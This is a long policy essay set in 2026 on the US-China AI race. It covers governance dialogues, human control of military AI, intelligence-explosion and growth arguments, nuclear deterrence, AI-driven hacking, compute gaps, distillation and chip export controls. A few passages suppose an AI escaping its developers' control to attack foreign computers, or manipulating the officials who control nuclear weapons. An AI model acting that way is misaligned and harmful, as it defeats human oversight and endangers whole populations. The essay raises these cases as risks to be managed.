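China has proposed its own institutions. In July 2025, three days after the White House published its plan for winning the AI race, the Chinese government released a Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai. The plan calls for a central role for the United Nations, help for poorer countries in building their own AI, and respect for national sovereignty. Premier Li Qiang also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. According to *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, China launched the organisation in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 founding members, and it soon had 37, mostly developing countries but also Russia.

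Western critics suspect that these proposals serve Chinese influence. Their suspicion has some basis. Rapley (2026) writes in *America and China are stuck in different AI races* that Beijing offers its own system of AI regulation as a model to trading partners that adopt Chinese AI. An organisation based in Shanghai could help to spread both the regulation and the technology. Under a strict principle of sovereignty, other countries would also have no grounds to object when a government uses AI to watch its own citizens.

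But the same suspicion applies to America's export packages, and a poor country may get useful training and cheap models from China's organisation whatever Beijing's motives. A fairer complaint is that the Action Plan sets no binding limits on Chinese laboratories and gives foreigners no right to inspect them. As it stands, it would do more to spread AI's benefits than to stop China, or anyone else, from becoming dominant.

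Rapley also reports that Beijing takes many of AI's dangers more seriously than Washington does, yet does not intend to slow down just because American companies fear their own systems. He says Chinese officials think the Americans are free to slow down themselves. This is discouraging for anyone who wants a joint pause. But a country that trails may refuse to slow down simply because it wants to catch up, so the refusal does not show that China is racing to superintelligence.

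### From Washington to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, when Joe Biden was president. Under Trump, the two governments discussed AI again during trade consultations in September 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes these exchanges as candid and constructive. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led them, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese outlet udn. Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington, but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026).

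The United States and China agreed to set up a standing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. They could not agree on a name for the dialogue. In the statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for all AI, while the Chinese State Council calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments also promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

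Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Bessent wanted to use the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings, compare ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and let each side alert the other to serious incidents. A warning channel could matter a great deal if an AI system escaped its developers' control and attacked computers in the other country, because the victim might otherwise take the attack for an act of war. The channel would work only if the government giving the warning told the truth and the other government believed it.

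Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. The next day, Bessent told CNBC the two had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). This is broader than President Biden's November 2024 understanding with Xi, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons.

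The agreement between the US and China is also much vaguer. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, says the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions keeping AI under human control but no military limits. The report also raises the question of whether an officer would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on 28 November that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

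Even a written agreement would be very difficult to verify, because an outsider cannot easily tell whether an officer weighed a decision or just accepted the machine's recommendation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments set clear limits on which decisions people must make.

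The leaders also disagreed publicly about AI in general. Xi called for cooperation on safety, while Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", which seems to rule out an international authority or binding limits on compute.

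Officials scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November. Three days earlier, Gilad Abiri had suggested in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two countries use it to discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would be a natural next step, because each government could impose such rules on its own companies without first working out how to inspect the other's.

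### Countries outside the two

An agreement between the United States and China might reduce the danger of war but still leave other countries subject to rules that those two governments wrote. Other countries have a claim to help write those rules because AI accidents and conflicts would affect them too. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular dialogue on AI governance, both open to people from every region. These bodies let countries express their views more than share in decisions, because neither can give orders to an AI laboratory.

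Some countries have more practical leverage. The Standard notes that Japan supplies vital chipmaking equipment and materials, while South Korea dominates advanced memory. Both belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group of 26 signatories that aims to secure the AI supply chain. Pax Silica is a non-binding political declaration, and its members still deal with China. Within days of signing a further declaration in November, Australia agreed to an AI dialogue with Beijing, and Singapore's prime minister spoke of practical cooperation. Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and China's new organisation.

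These countries are practising their own balance of power. Suppliers such as Japan could in principle demand a vote in return for their equipment, but most poorer countries have nothing so scarce to withhold. Stronger states would have to choose to give them a share of control, and so far have offered them products and training more readily than votes.

### Whether strength brings agreement

Supporters of a lead reply that a country gets better agreements when it negotiates from strength. They argue that China has little reason to accept inspections or limits if it expects to overtake the United States anyway. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that competition would not affect the military agreement. The Cold War offers some support for the supporters' argument. NATO began to deploy new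 medium-range missiles in Europe in 1983, and four years later the Soviet Union signed a treaty that eliminated such missiles on both sides and allowed inspectors to verify compliance.

Critics can answer that the United States failed to get an agreement on atomic weapons in 1946, when it alone had the bomb. The superpowers signed their first treaty limiting long-range missiles in 1972, when their arsenals were roughly equal. Even when they signed the missile treaty of 1987, each could still destroy the other, so that treaty shows the value of strength without dominance.

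A large lead makes a deal to share control less attractive to both sides. The leader has less to gain by sharing something it expects to have to itself, and the follower has less reason to trust the leader to keep its word. Both have most to gain from a deal while neither is sure who will win. Aschenbrenner would wait until the United States was clearly winning before offering China a deal, but by then only American goodwill would hold the United States to its side of it.

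The weeks around the Shenzhen meeting gave evidence for both camps. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Xi still met Trump and called for cooperation on AI safety, so the pressure did not end the talks, but it did not win a visible concession either. Chip controls are useful in a negotiation only if Washington is willing to relax them in return for something, such as inspections, but Bessent presented them as a way to stay ahead.

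## Would a lead in AI give one country power over the others?

People who hope for American dominance and people who fear it both assume that better AI would let one government give orders to others. Better models don't do that by themselves. A country with a lead would have to:

1. use its models to speed up research, above all research on AI itself;
2. turn that research into new weapons or much faster economic growth;
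3. build and deploy the results at scale;
4. make other governments give way.

If each of the four steps had a 70 per cent chance of success, to use invented figures, the chance of all four succeeding would be 24 per cent. But a country might not need every step, since hacking does not require factories. The OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) adds that AI could help a government understand events and adapt to them, which would be useful in any negotiation.

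### When AI does the research

The case that a lead would have large effects starts with the intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI and fit years of progress into months. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain how this might happen in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* If AI could do an expert's research at roughly today's running costs, one developer's computers could do the work of millions of top researchers, whereas the leading companies now employ thousands. Those AI researchers would make AI more efficient, so the same computers could run more or smarter AI researchers, which would then improve AI further. New chips take years to design and make, but a company can use better software almost immediately.

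The main obstacle is that discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Economists use a number, *r*, to describe whether progress can overcome this. It is roughly how many times the effective research workforce doubles each time total research effort doubles. Progress fades if *r* is below 1, stays steady if it is exactly 1, and accelerates if it is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be improving ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation.

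At that pace, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's speed. The follower might still reach each level only six months after the leader, but the leader could do far more with that lead.

A small lead in AI may not be enough for a country to dominate its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a country whose AI had reached level 30 on some scale might dominate a rival at level 15 but gain little over one at level 29. If dominance requires a wide gap, an intelligence explosion is the most plausible way to open one quickly, provided that the leading country keeps control of its AI and its rivals don't steal the models.

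AI already does much of the work at AI companies. Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. It also reports that, as rated by its own models, the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 failed some research debugging tasks that experienced people could finish in hours or days.

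These figures imply a smaller speed-up than they appear to. If 26 per cent of the work took no human time, the same staff would finish everything about 35 per cent faster, which is useful but far from tenfold. Chan and colleagues judge that the gains have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching it. The group of 22 includes staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, companies that benefit when people believe their products will soon be enormously powerful, but also academics such as Geoffrey Hinton who have warned against that power.

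Limited computing power could stop the process. Researchers test ideas by running experiments, and if those experiments must grow in proportion to the largest models, the limited data available suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the experiments must grow this way. Training a frontier model can also take three months or more, however quickly its designers think.

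### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might gain control without threatening anyone, by growing to make up most of the world economy. Tom Davidson, one of Chan's co-authors, explores this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he calls speculative.

Countries that grow at the same steady rate keep the same shares of world output. Davidson argues that AGI could end this, because a country could spend its output on more AI and robots, which would produce more output to spend. Bigger economies would then grow faster. Suppose two trading blocs have 60 and 40 per cent of world output, and each bloc's growth rate is proportional to its output, starting at 6 per cent a year for the larger and 4 per cent for the smaller. The larger bloc would have 69 per cent of their combined output after ten years and 86 per cent after 15. The growth assumption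 fails soon afterwards, because it gives the larger bloc infinite output during the seventeenth year.

A country needs more than half of world output to win in this way, because otherwise the rest of the world could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson thinks a rise in its share comparable to Britain's in the Industrial Revolution would take it to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies already have more than half between them.

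Davidson is fairly convinced by one objection, that other countries would copy the leader's inventions. For example, American companies would compete to sell AI to German factories, and the new robots would be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block profitable sales even to friendly democracies. He thinks a group that had seized power, or an American-led bloc determined to leave the autocracies behind, might do so.

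An ordinary liberal democracy would find it hard to outgrow the rest of the world, because its companies are free to trade. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, which let some countries pull away from the rest. But it also promises dominance through technology exports, which would help other countries keep up.

Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth very much. A RAND simulation of 2025 to 2045 suggests that embracing AI agents could make an economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. An economy that grew at 5.8 per cent a year instead of 2 would be about 44 per cent larger after a decade. That would pay for a much bigger army, but China has grown faster than 5.8 per cent a year for long periods without gaining control of any other country's government.

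### From a design to an army

Electricity changed war profoundly over several decades, and *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) uses that history to predict the effects of AI. Inventors developed the electric dynamo and the steam turbine generator in the 1870s and 1880s. Electricity played a notable part in the First World War, and armed forces were still finding new uses for it in the 1930s. Each branch had to adopt it separately, for radios, searchlights, submarines and aiming guns, and much of the benefit came indirectly, from more productive factories.

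Ding and Dafoe's history only partly supports the sceptics. They reject the idea that technologies like electricity spread so easily that laggards always catch up. Russia was the first country to use electronic countermeasures in battle, in 1904, but its electrical industry was too weak for its forces to benefit fully from electrification. Its electricity output per person didn't reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. A lead in AI could likewise give a country a large and lasting military advantage if its wider economy used AI well. Unlike electricity, AI might also shorten the delay by doing some of the redesigning itself.

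A country that used AI to invent better weapons would still have to build them and learn to use them. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection published by RAND, the political scientist James Fearon imagines that AI discovers how to make drone swarms work very well. Managers would then have to set up factories and officers would have to reorganise their units, and both would have to make thousands of small decisions, often with people who want different things. Fearon suspects that the biggest military gains will go to whichever country uses AI to make its arms industry radically more efficient.

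The American war against Iran in 2026 showed how manufacturing capacity can limit an army that uses AI. The historian Niall Ferguson describes the war in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026). With AI helping to find and select targets, the United States struck more than 2,000 in four days, but it used up so much of its stock of certain weapons that manufacturers will need many months to replace them. Iran still closed the Strait of Hormuz, mostly with threats and a small number of drones and mines. Ferguson thinks press reports exaggerated AI's role in the campaign, so the war is an imperfect test of AI's military value.

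Forethought roughly estimates that the world's machines and factories could double about once a year after AGI, though Davidson now thinks very rapid software progress might make this faster. At the original rate, the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wants would allow one or two doublings. China starts with a larger manufacturing sector than the United States. According to Ferguson, it also keeps up in generating electricity, builds data centres quickly and has a near-monopoly on gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need. The United States might therefore spend most of such a lead catching up with China in production.

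### Whether nuclear weapons would still protect a rival

The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* considers the possibility that superintelligence would produce a "wonder weapon" able to disable an enemy's command systems and overwhelm its defences. Aschenbrenner's submarine-hunting sensors and tiny drones are similar ideas. Fearon doubts that any such technology would free a country from the fear of nuclear retaliation.

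Fearon argues that nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet nobody can safely invade it. America has thousands more warheads, but this hasn't persuaded North Korea to give up its own. Fearon compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He says a crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk, so a weaker country can win if it cares more about the result.

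To escape nuclear retaliation, the leader would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its rival's weapons or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to find every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden bomb at about the same time. Thousands of pieces of equipment would have to work in an operation that nobody could rehearse. The rival could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or move its missile submarines into a large lake. If the leader's missile defences became perfect, the rival could smuggle small bombs into the leader's cities or hide them on the seabed.

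Some of these countermeasures would be terrifying, and Fearon accepts that a scramble to restore deterrence would be dangerous. He admits he has no answer to AI that could manipulate the people who control the weapons, though he thinks a country facing that would have worse problems. Rendall and colleagues object that he discounts superintelligence partly because it is hard to imagine, which doesn't make it improbable. Their objection is a fair reason to be uncertain whether deterrence would hold, but advocates of dominance need a reason to expect it to collapse.

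A commentary from LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, concludes that the winner of the AGI race won't rule the world if deterrence remains intact. If AGI threatens deterrence, the commentary argues, it puts everyone in grave danger, whoever wins.

Fearon's argument applies only to countries that have nuclear weapons or a reliable ally that does. Most countries have neither, and a country that led in AI could use better drones and targeting to win wars against them more easily. Even a nuclear power could lose territory that it would not risk its cities to keep. Fearon gives the example of a Chinese attempt to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. AI might also give a country a large but temporary advantage if it found all of an enemy's intrusions into that country's networks while crippling the enemy's communications. So a lead could give the United States or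 China considerable power over weaker states without letting either dominate the other.

### The American nuclear monopoly

For four years the United States was the only country with the atomic bomb. James Byrnes, Truman's first secretary of state after the war, hoped the bomb would make the Soviet Union more manageable. Stalin nevertheless helped communist governments take power across eastern Europe, and in June 1948 he blocked the land routes to West Berlin. Truman sent bombers to Britain, but none could carry an atomic bomb. The western powers supplied the city by air until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949.

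One reason was that the arsenal was small. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later, when the Soviet army could probably still have overrun much of western Europe. The threat was also out of proportion to most of the disputes. Stalin could reasonably doubt that Truman would destroy Soviet cities over who governed Czechoslovakia, and Stalin took care not to look frightened. Ferguson stresses American self-restraint, and Truman did come to regard the bomb as a last resort. The monopoly didn't make Stalin obey the United States. It may have deterred a Soviet attack on western Europe, though nobody knows whether he wanted to make one.

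Ferguson uses these years as an imperfect analogy for the present. AI differs from the bomb in ways that could make it more useful for coercion. A government can't destroy half a city to win a trade dispute, but it could use AI to shut down a port's computers for a day and deny responsibility. Copying a model takes minutes, whereas building a bomb took months, so computing power would limit the size of a leader's AI arsenal. AI could also help design its successors.

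Other differences make coercion harder. China already has nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union lacked at the time. Its AI is months behind America's, so the United States has no monopoly to exploit. American companies also sell their models, whereas nobody sold the atomic bomb.

### Claude Mythos Preview

An AI lead could turn into power fastest through hacking, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview of April 2026 was unusually good at it. Ferguson reports that the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system used in firewalls, that would have let an attacker crash any computer running it. The model also linked several flaws in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine. He quotes the analyst Naveen Krishnan, who says this could favour attackers because they need only one usable flaw, while defenders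 have to find and repair them all.

Anthropic used its advantage mainly for defence. Under Project Glasswing, it gave more than 50 large organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, access to the model and $100 million in usage credits. Ferguson regards the project as a show of strength aimed at Anthropic's competitors. He doesn't describe any attempt by Washington to use the model to extract a concession from Beijing, although any use by spies would presumably be secret.

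How long the advantage lasts depends on who is trying to catch up. By 2 June, Ferguson thought OpenAI's GPT-5.5 might already match Mythos, which would mean the lead over other American companies had lasted less than two months. Anthropic expected foreign and freely available models to match Mythos within six to 18 months, between October 2026 and October 2027. Ferguson forecast that America's lead over China would be six months or more. Even with an equal model, Chinese hackers would have less computing power to run it on.

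Using Mythos defensively also gave up some of the American advantage. Once developers repair a flaw in Linux, American spies can't exploit it either, and Chinese companies that install the update become safer too. A government that wanted to coerce China would have kept the flaws secret, leaving its own banks and hospitals exposed to anyone else who found them. Mythos gave Americans a temporary head start in protecting themselves, but this is weak evidence about what a government that wanted to attack could do with a far more capable model.

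### Findings that would favour each view

| Question | Would favour large effects | Would favour limited effects |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI speed up AI research? | Progress keeps accelerating without a matching rise in computing power | Experiments need ever more computing power, and the pace levels off |
| Can the leader build what AI designs? | Automated factories multiply within months | New weapons still take years to reach the armed forces |
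| Does nuclear deterrence survive? | AI can track missile submarines despite decoys | Cheap countermeasures keep defeating better sensors |
| Do other governments give way? | A nuclear power yields on a vital interest because of a rival's AI | Countries with weaker AI continue to resist, as Iran did at Hormuz |

At present the evidence for large effects is strongest on the first question and very limited on the last two. A government could learn more about the first fairly soon, because the companies have the data. Chan and colleagues want them to report how much research AI does, how fast models are improving, and how they divide spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. Evidence on deterrence will be much harder to get, because a navy that could follow every enemy submarine would keep that secret, and no government can test a disarming strike without starting a nuclear war.

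## Can the United States keep its lead, and would slowing down lose it?

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." If he is right, a six-month American pause would use up most of the lead. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that publishes on AI risk, quotes Sacks but disagrees with him. It argues that China keeps up only with American help, so Chinese laboratories might slow down if American ones did.

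### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index of capability. On that index, the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and the gap has stayed between four and 14 months. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Epoch had found a gap of six to seven months between two recent models, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

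Government testers have reached similar estimates. The Chinese company Moonshot claimed that its Kimi K3 was comparable to the best American models, but a joint American and British assessment put it about six months behind in hacking ability, Chris McGuire said in a Council on Foreign Relations discussion. Britain's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese models matched American-style closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV. For most of 2025, the institute had estimated the gap at six to ten months, so China seems to have been catching up. Tom's Hardware wrote in November that the gap could widen to nine months.

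Some smaller figures measure different gaps. Caixin Global (2026) reports a 2.7 per cent gap in performance from Stanford University's AI Index, but a few points on a test can represent many months of work. Epoch's figure of four months compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, regardless of country.

A seven-month gap means that Chinese models can now do what American models could do seven months ago. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that this is different from how long China will take to reach today's American level. A government deciding whether to slow down needs the second number, which is a forecast.

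These comparisons also leave out models that companies have finished but not released. According to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, said that the true gap might be widening for this reason. A ChinaTalk analysis of a possible American slowdown adds about two months to the lead, because American companies often hold back their best models for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

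### Why the compute ratios differ

Published estimates of America's advantage in computing power run from about 5 to 1 to about 50 to 1. Most of them could be right, because they count different things:

- **About 5 to 1.** Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis of October 2025, in which the United States controlled 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14 per cent.
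- **About 7 to 1.** The China analyst Dan Wang gives this figure for the two countries' capacity in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, an essay of November 2026, but he does not say what it includes.
- **About 11 to 1.** Anthropic cites this as a forecast of what the United States would have if it tightened its restrictions, so it does not describe the present.
- **About 16 to 1.** The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, compares the leading American laboratories with the Chinese ones, and includes the computing power that the Chinese laboratories rent abroad.
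- **About 50 to 1.** 80,000 Hours uses this figure for how much new AI computing power each country makes. It is so high because it leaves out the American chips that China buys, rents or smuggles.

The 16-to-1 ratio is the most useful for predicting who will have the best models, since it compares the companies that build them. National ratios are more useful for predicting how widely each country can use AI. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares AI systems to employees and argues that a country with ten times the computing power can put ten times as many AI systems to work.

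The Institute for Progress also calculates, based on how models have improved with more computing power in the past, that a 16-to-1 advantage in computing power should put American laboratories about 13 months ahead. That is a little over three months for each doubling of the advantage. The measured gap is only about half the predicted 13 months, and the institute attributes the difference to distillation.

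### What keeps China close

China has plenty of talented researchers. More than half of the world's leading AI researchers took their first degree there, according to 80,000 Hours, and a growing number stay to work. Researchers in China have also made advances in getting more out of fewer chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Congress in April 2026 that American laboratories also pursue efficiency, but that it is much more central for Chinese laboratories, largely out of necessity.

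Efficiency alone probably does not explain how China keeps up. Anson Ho of Epoch AI argues that a method helps a laboratory with few chips catch up only if it helps that laboratory more than it helps richer rivals. American companies can read about a Chinese discovery, apply it on far more chips, and run more experiments of their own.

Distillation does help the follower more. American companies now use more than half of their computing power for methods related to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem repeatedly until it finds what works. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* explains that a follower can skip much of this trial and error by learning from the results. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own best model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent.

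Chinese companies distill American models on a large scale. Anthropic reported in early 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models, as Toner (2026) told the Senate. By September it had accused five companies of collecting more than 180 million messages in five months, and said Alibaba had collected most of them. This breached Anthropic's terms of service. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's improvement and credits changes in the model's design.

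Nobody outside the laboratories knows how much progress has come from distillation. The Institute for Progress estimates about six and a half months' worth, based on little evidence. Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the benefits are very uneven: distillation produces large gains in some abilities, but much of the rest is routine data processing. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, asks policymakers to establish how much distillation contributes before they restrict access to models.

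ChinaTalk's analyst prefers the word "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind another rider. A laboratory a few months behind can read what American researchers publish and avoid methods that failed. It can also buy training data and practice tasks for a fraction of what the leader paid. A spy could also steal a research secret or a whole model, though theft is the hardest part of drafting to measure.

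China also depends on American chips. 80,000 Hours expects them to provide about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027. China buys some of them legally, including more than a million graphics cards in 2026 that fell just under the limits in American rules. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had also brought in the equivalent of 660,000 NVIDIA H100 chips by the end of 2025, although the true number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

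Until November 2026, Chinese companies could also rent the best chips in other countries. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia carrying their training data in suitcases full of hard drives, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the finished model. According to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power and smuggling another fifth.

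### What holds China back

China cannot make enough good chips of its own. The most advanced chipmaking machines come from one Dutch company, ASML, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019, so Chinese factories use older machines. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, says that NVIDIA's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that Huawei's newest chip still trails one NVIDIA released in 2022.

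AI chips also need very fast memory, which the United States has barred from sale to China since December 2024. Huawei used Chinese-made memory in only about 16 per cent of its AI chips in 2026, and relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes for the rest. The Chinese company CXMT has begun to make a type of memory that South Korean firms first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to the Hindustan Times.

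Chinese laboratories also have less money. The six leading ones together earn about 10 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, partly because most of them give their best models away. Alibaba and Tencent can pay for AI out of their other businesses, but Moonshot and Zhipu make no profit and must keep releasing impressive models to raise money.

### How the export controls work

An American company needs a licence to ship chips above a certain performance level to China, and the rules also cover many foreign-made products that use American technology. Washington introduced the main controls in October 2022. A year later it barred exports to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the 2023 rule did not expressly cover renting, so data centres in Southeast Asia bought the chips and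 sold Chinese companies time on them.

American officials knew about this and let it continue. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that they may have done so because renting kept Chinese customers dependent on American technology and let Washington see what those customers were doing and cut off their access later.

In January 2026, the Trump administration approved sales to China of the H200, a powerful NVIDIA chip but not its newest. Beijing then discouraged companies from buying it, to protect Chinese chipmakers. By December China had in effect blocked imports, although many H200s were reportedly sitting in Hong Kong. American rules still kept NVIDIA's best chips out of China.

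On 19 November, the United States restricted the rental of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Under the new rule, described in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals roughly 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is far too few to train a frontier model. It applies worldwide, and to chips a data centre already has. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials fear smuggling.

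Some data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission, and officials will decide case by case. Congress is considering several stricter bills. NVIDIA announced on 30 November that it had begun using technology to track where its chips are.

### Whether the controls slow China down

In January 2026, executives from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu cited US chip export controls as a reason why China had little chance of catching up, although Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) reports that one analyst suspected they were lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia's H200 chips. Tencent's president has since told investors that the company will train its models more slowly.

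The November rule may already be having an effect. Zhipu's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, missed its expected November release, and one person told Reuters that the rule could delay it into 2027, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). A person familiar with Moonshot said the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its foreign computing power. But the rule was only a week old when Reuters reported the delay, so it can't fully explain the delay unless data centres had begun turning Chinese customers away earlier.

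The effect on China as a whole may be smaller than these reports suggest. If Chinese laboratories lost a quarter of their computing power, the American advantage would rise from 16 to 1 to about 21 to 1. By the Institute for Progress's conversion, this would add less than six weeks to the lead. Losing the smuggled chips as well would bring the total to about three months. Companies that rent most of their best chips would suffer much more. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, names Moonshot and Alibaba among those that depend more heavily on rented chips.

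American companies have also made distillation harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect customers who are copying the models. Anthropic says early evidence shows that distillers collect 90 to 99 per cent less data, but it expects them to find ways round its defences. Resellers in China already offer access to Claude through foreign connections. A programmer who uses Claude also needs to see the code it writes and the tools it uses, and a rival can learn from those without seeing any reasoning.

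Kyle Chan told VOA that measures against distillation would probably hurt some Chinese laboratories sooner than a shortage of rented chips would, because these laboratories use copied answers to refine existing models between major releases. A chip shortage would do more to delay the next flagship model, since building a new model's basic abilities takes the most computing power.

### Whether the controls create a stronger rival

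Triolo thinks the whole policy is a mistake. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay for The Cairo Review, he argues that the controls have cost chip companies in the United States and allied countries hundreds of billions of dollars, provoked Chinese limits on exports of critical minerals, and made an agreement on AI safety harder to reach. He also fears that Beijing might move against Taiwan if it thought American companies were close to building AGI with chips made there. Huawei has begun rebuilding the entire chip supply chain inside China.

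Huawei's sales support his last point. The company expected about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion the year before, as NVIDIA's share of the Chinese market collapsed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Zhipu and DeepSeek are both adapting their software to Huawei's chips, and each Chinese laboratory that does so makes the chips more attractive to the next one.

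But China wanted its own chip industry before the controls existed. Anthropic points out that Beijing launched its main industrial programmes years earlier. Beijing's resistance to the H200 is even better evidence, because it shows that the government will protect Huawei even when the United States offers to sell chips. More American sales might slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency a little, but they would give its laboratories better chips in the meantime.

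Triolo himself told VOA in December 2026 that China's chip industry still struggled to supply enough computing power for training. He said 2027 would be critical for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. Wang expects Chinese chips to take at least another decade to become competitive, and Amodei's estimate is similar. The case for the controls therefore still depends largely on powerful AI arriving before then.

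### What would happen if American laboratories released models later

ChinaTalk's analysis assumes that China starts six to seven months behind the United States, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if China could not follow American laboratories closely. It considers two kinds of slowdown. In one, American laboratories keep building at full speed but test each model for longer before releasing it. In the other, the government limits how much computing power the laboratories may use or how far they may automate their research.

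It gives the example of a release delay. Suppose China gains six months of progress by following the Americans. If American laboratories hold back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese laboratories have about six months' less American work to learn from, and the balance between the two countries may hardly change.

The example becomes clearer, and a little stranger, with dates. Suppose American laboratories improve steadily, release every model as soon as they finish it, and see Chinese laboratories match it seven months later. Then they start to hold each new model for six months. If Chinese laboratories could make no progress without new American models to study, the gaps would change as follows:

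| Time since the delays began | China's gap behind the best released American model | China's gap behind the best model inside American laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 7 months | 7 months |
| After 6 months | 1 month | 7 months |
| After 13 months | 7 months | 13 months |

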